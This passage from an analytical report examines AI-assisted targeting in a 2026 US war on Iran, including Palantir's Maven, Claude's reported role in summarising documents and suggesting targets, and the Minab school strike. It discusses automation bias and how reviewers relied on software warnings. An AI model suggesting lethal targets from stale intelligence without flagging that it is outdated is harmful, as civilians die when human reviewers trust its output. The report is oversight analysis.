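In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a much broader product than the early detection algorithms. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data. It can suggest targets, rank them and help choose weapons, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes a dashboard that presents this information to the officials who make decisions. Operators therefore seem to have had access to at least some source data, but there is no public description of what appeared beside each target.

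Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. If it summarised old documents without giving their dates, the summaries could have read like current assessments.

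O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By July the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the command had mostly run out of listed targets.

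A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners had prepared many of these over years. Twenty officers on duty around the clock, for example, could each have spent almost half an hour on every target they reviewed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for review, but gave no figure. No review time is public for the Iran targets, whereas 20 seconds was reported in Gaza.

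Several people could in principle have stopped a planned strike. Former officers told Albergotti that military lawyers examine the target lists and that human reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Pentagon officials say that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself and that commanders make the final decision. These accounts describe the procedure but don't show how often anyone objected. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

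### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put it above 165. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In March, Michigan Public (2026), citing one unnamed official, reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault.

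Suspicion first fell on AI, and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blamed people instead. They said the site was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, because it had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. The school had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times cites.

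In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck intelligence that was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That account shifts the blame from the analysts who kept the list to the people who decided to use it without checking.

September's reports on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to a combination of causes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, gives details. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag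 outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Its headline is stronger than its summary, which lists reliance on Maven as one contributing cause alongside old intelligence and the staff cuts. These explanations are compatible, since people could have failed to update the list, ignored warnings about it and assumed that the software would catch what they had missed.

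If the reports about Central Command staff are right, the staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias that does not depend on a persuasive recommendation and that most of the experiments could not measure. The evidence comes from unnamed officials describing findings that the Pentagon had still not released by 26 November.

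### Whether a display could have exposed the old intelligence

Some displays could have revealed the change at Minab, but accurately explaining why the site was on the list might have made matters worse. The information in the table existed before the strike, though operators may not have had access to all of it.

| Display | What it could have shown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the recommendation | The military database listed a Revolutionary Guard facility | The reason matched the record, so it would have seemed sound |
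| Date of the intelligence | The entry was years old | Many other targets had old entries |
| Old and recent images side by side | New walls, a separate entrance and a football pitch | Someone had to look and recognise a school |
| List of sources searched | The 2019 note was in an unconnected system | It would not have shown what the note contained |

Reasons in the ship experiment had the same weakness. A date would have given a reviewer cause to look further, although report times did not help people in the convoy experiment. The date would be more useful with a rule, such as one barring approval of a site until someone has compared its old image with one from the past month.

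Such a rule need not take long to follow. If 400 of 1,000 planned targets had old records and each comparison took five minutes, ten analysts could finish in less than three and a half hours. Some changes would need further investigation, and images can miss a change of use, such as a barracks becoming a clinic, if the roof looks the same. But planners had years to prepare these targets, so the speed of the war does not explain why nobody compared the images earlier.

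Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target. If reviewers had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have requested a closer computer analysis, but the sources did not know whether anyone did so at Minab. Reviewers request that analysis only when they are already suspicious, so it does little to catch errors in a record that looks ordinary.

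### Maven's new warnings

The military has since changed Maven in ways that address this weakness. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military has also added more public information and stricter reviews of planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an outdated entry may remain after Maven flags it.

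These warnings give analysts a specific possible error to investigate. But they may also strengthen the assumption, which reportedly contributed to the strike, that a target without a warning is safe to approve. If analysts would find half of the outdated records by checking for themselves, but stopped checking because they relied on software that finds 40%, more errors would remain.

The Pentagon has not published what share of outdated records Maven now catches, or what analysts do when it raises no warning. The Pentagon could measure both in training, using test cases in which only some outdated records carry warnings. Comparing analysts with and without the new display would show whether it improved their judgment or only moved their attention to the flagged targets.

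Measuring the effect in combat is harder because someone has to establish afterwards what each target was. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". By July, leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence on Minab, according to the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* in Egypt Independent (2026).

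Investigators would also need to know what the operator saw, how long they looked and what they decided. A record of strikes would not be enough, because it leaves out the targets that operators rejected. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes aided by Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria is classified, which suggests that someone may have counted them. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* raises the possibility that the United States does not record the use of AI in individual strikes at all. If so, even the military could not tell from its own records whether Maven's explanations had helped.
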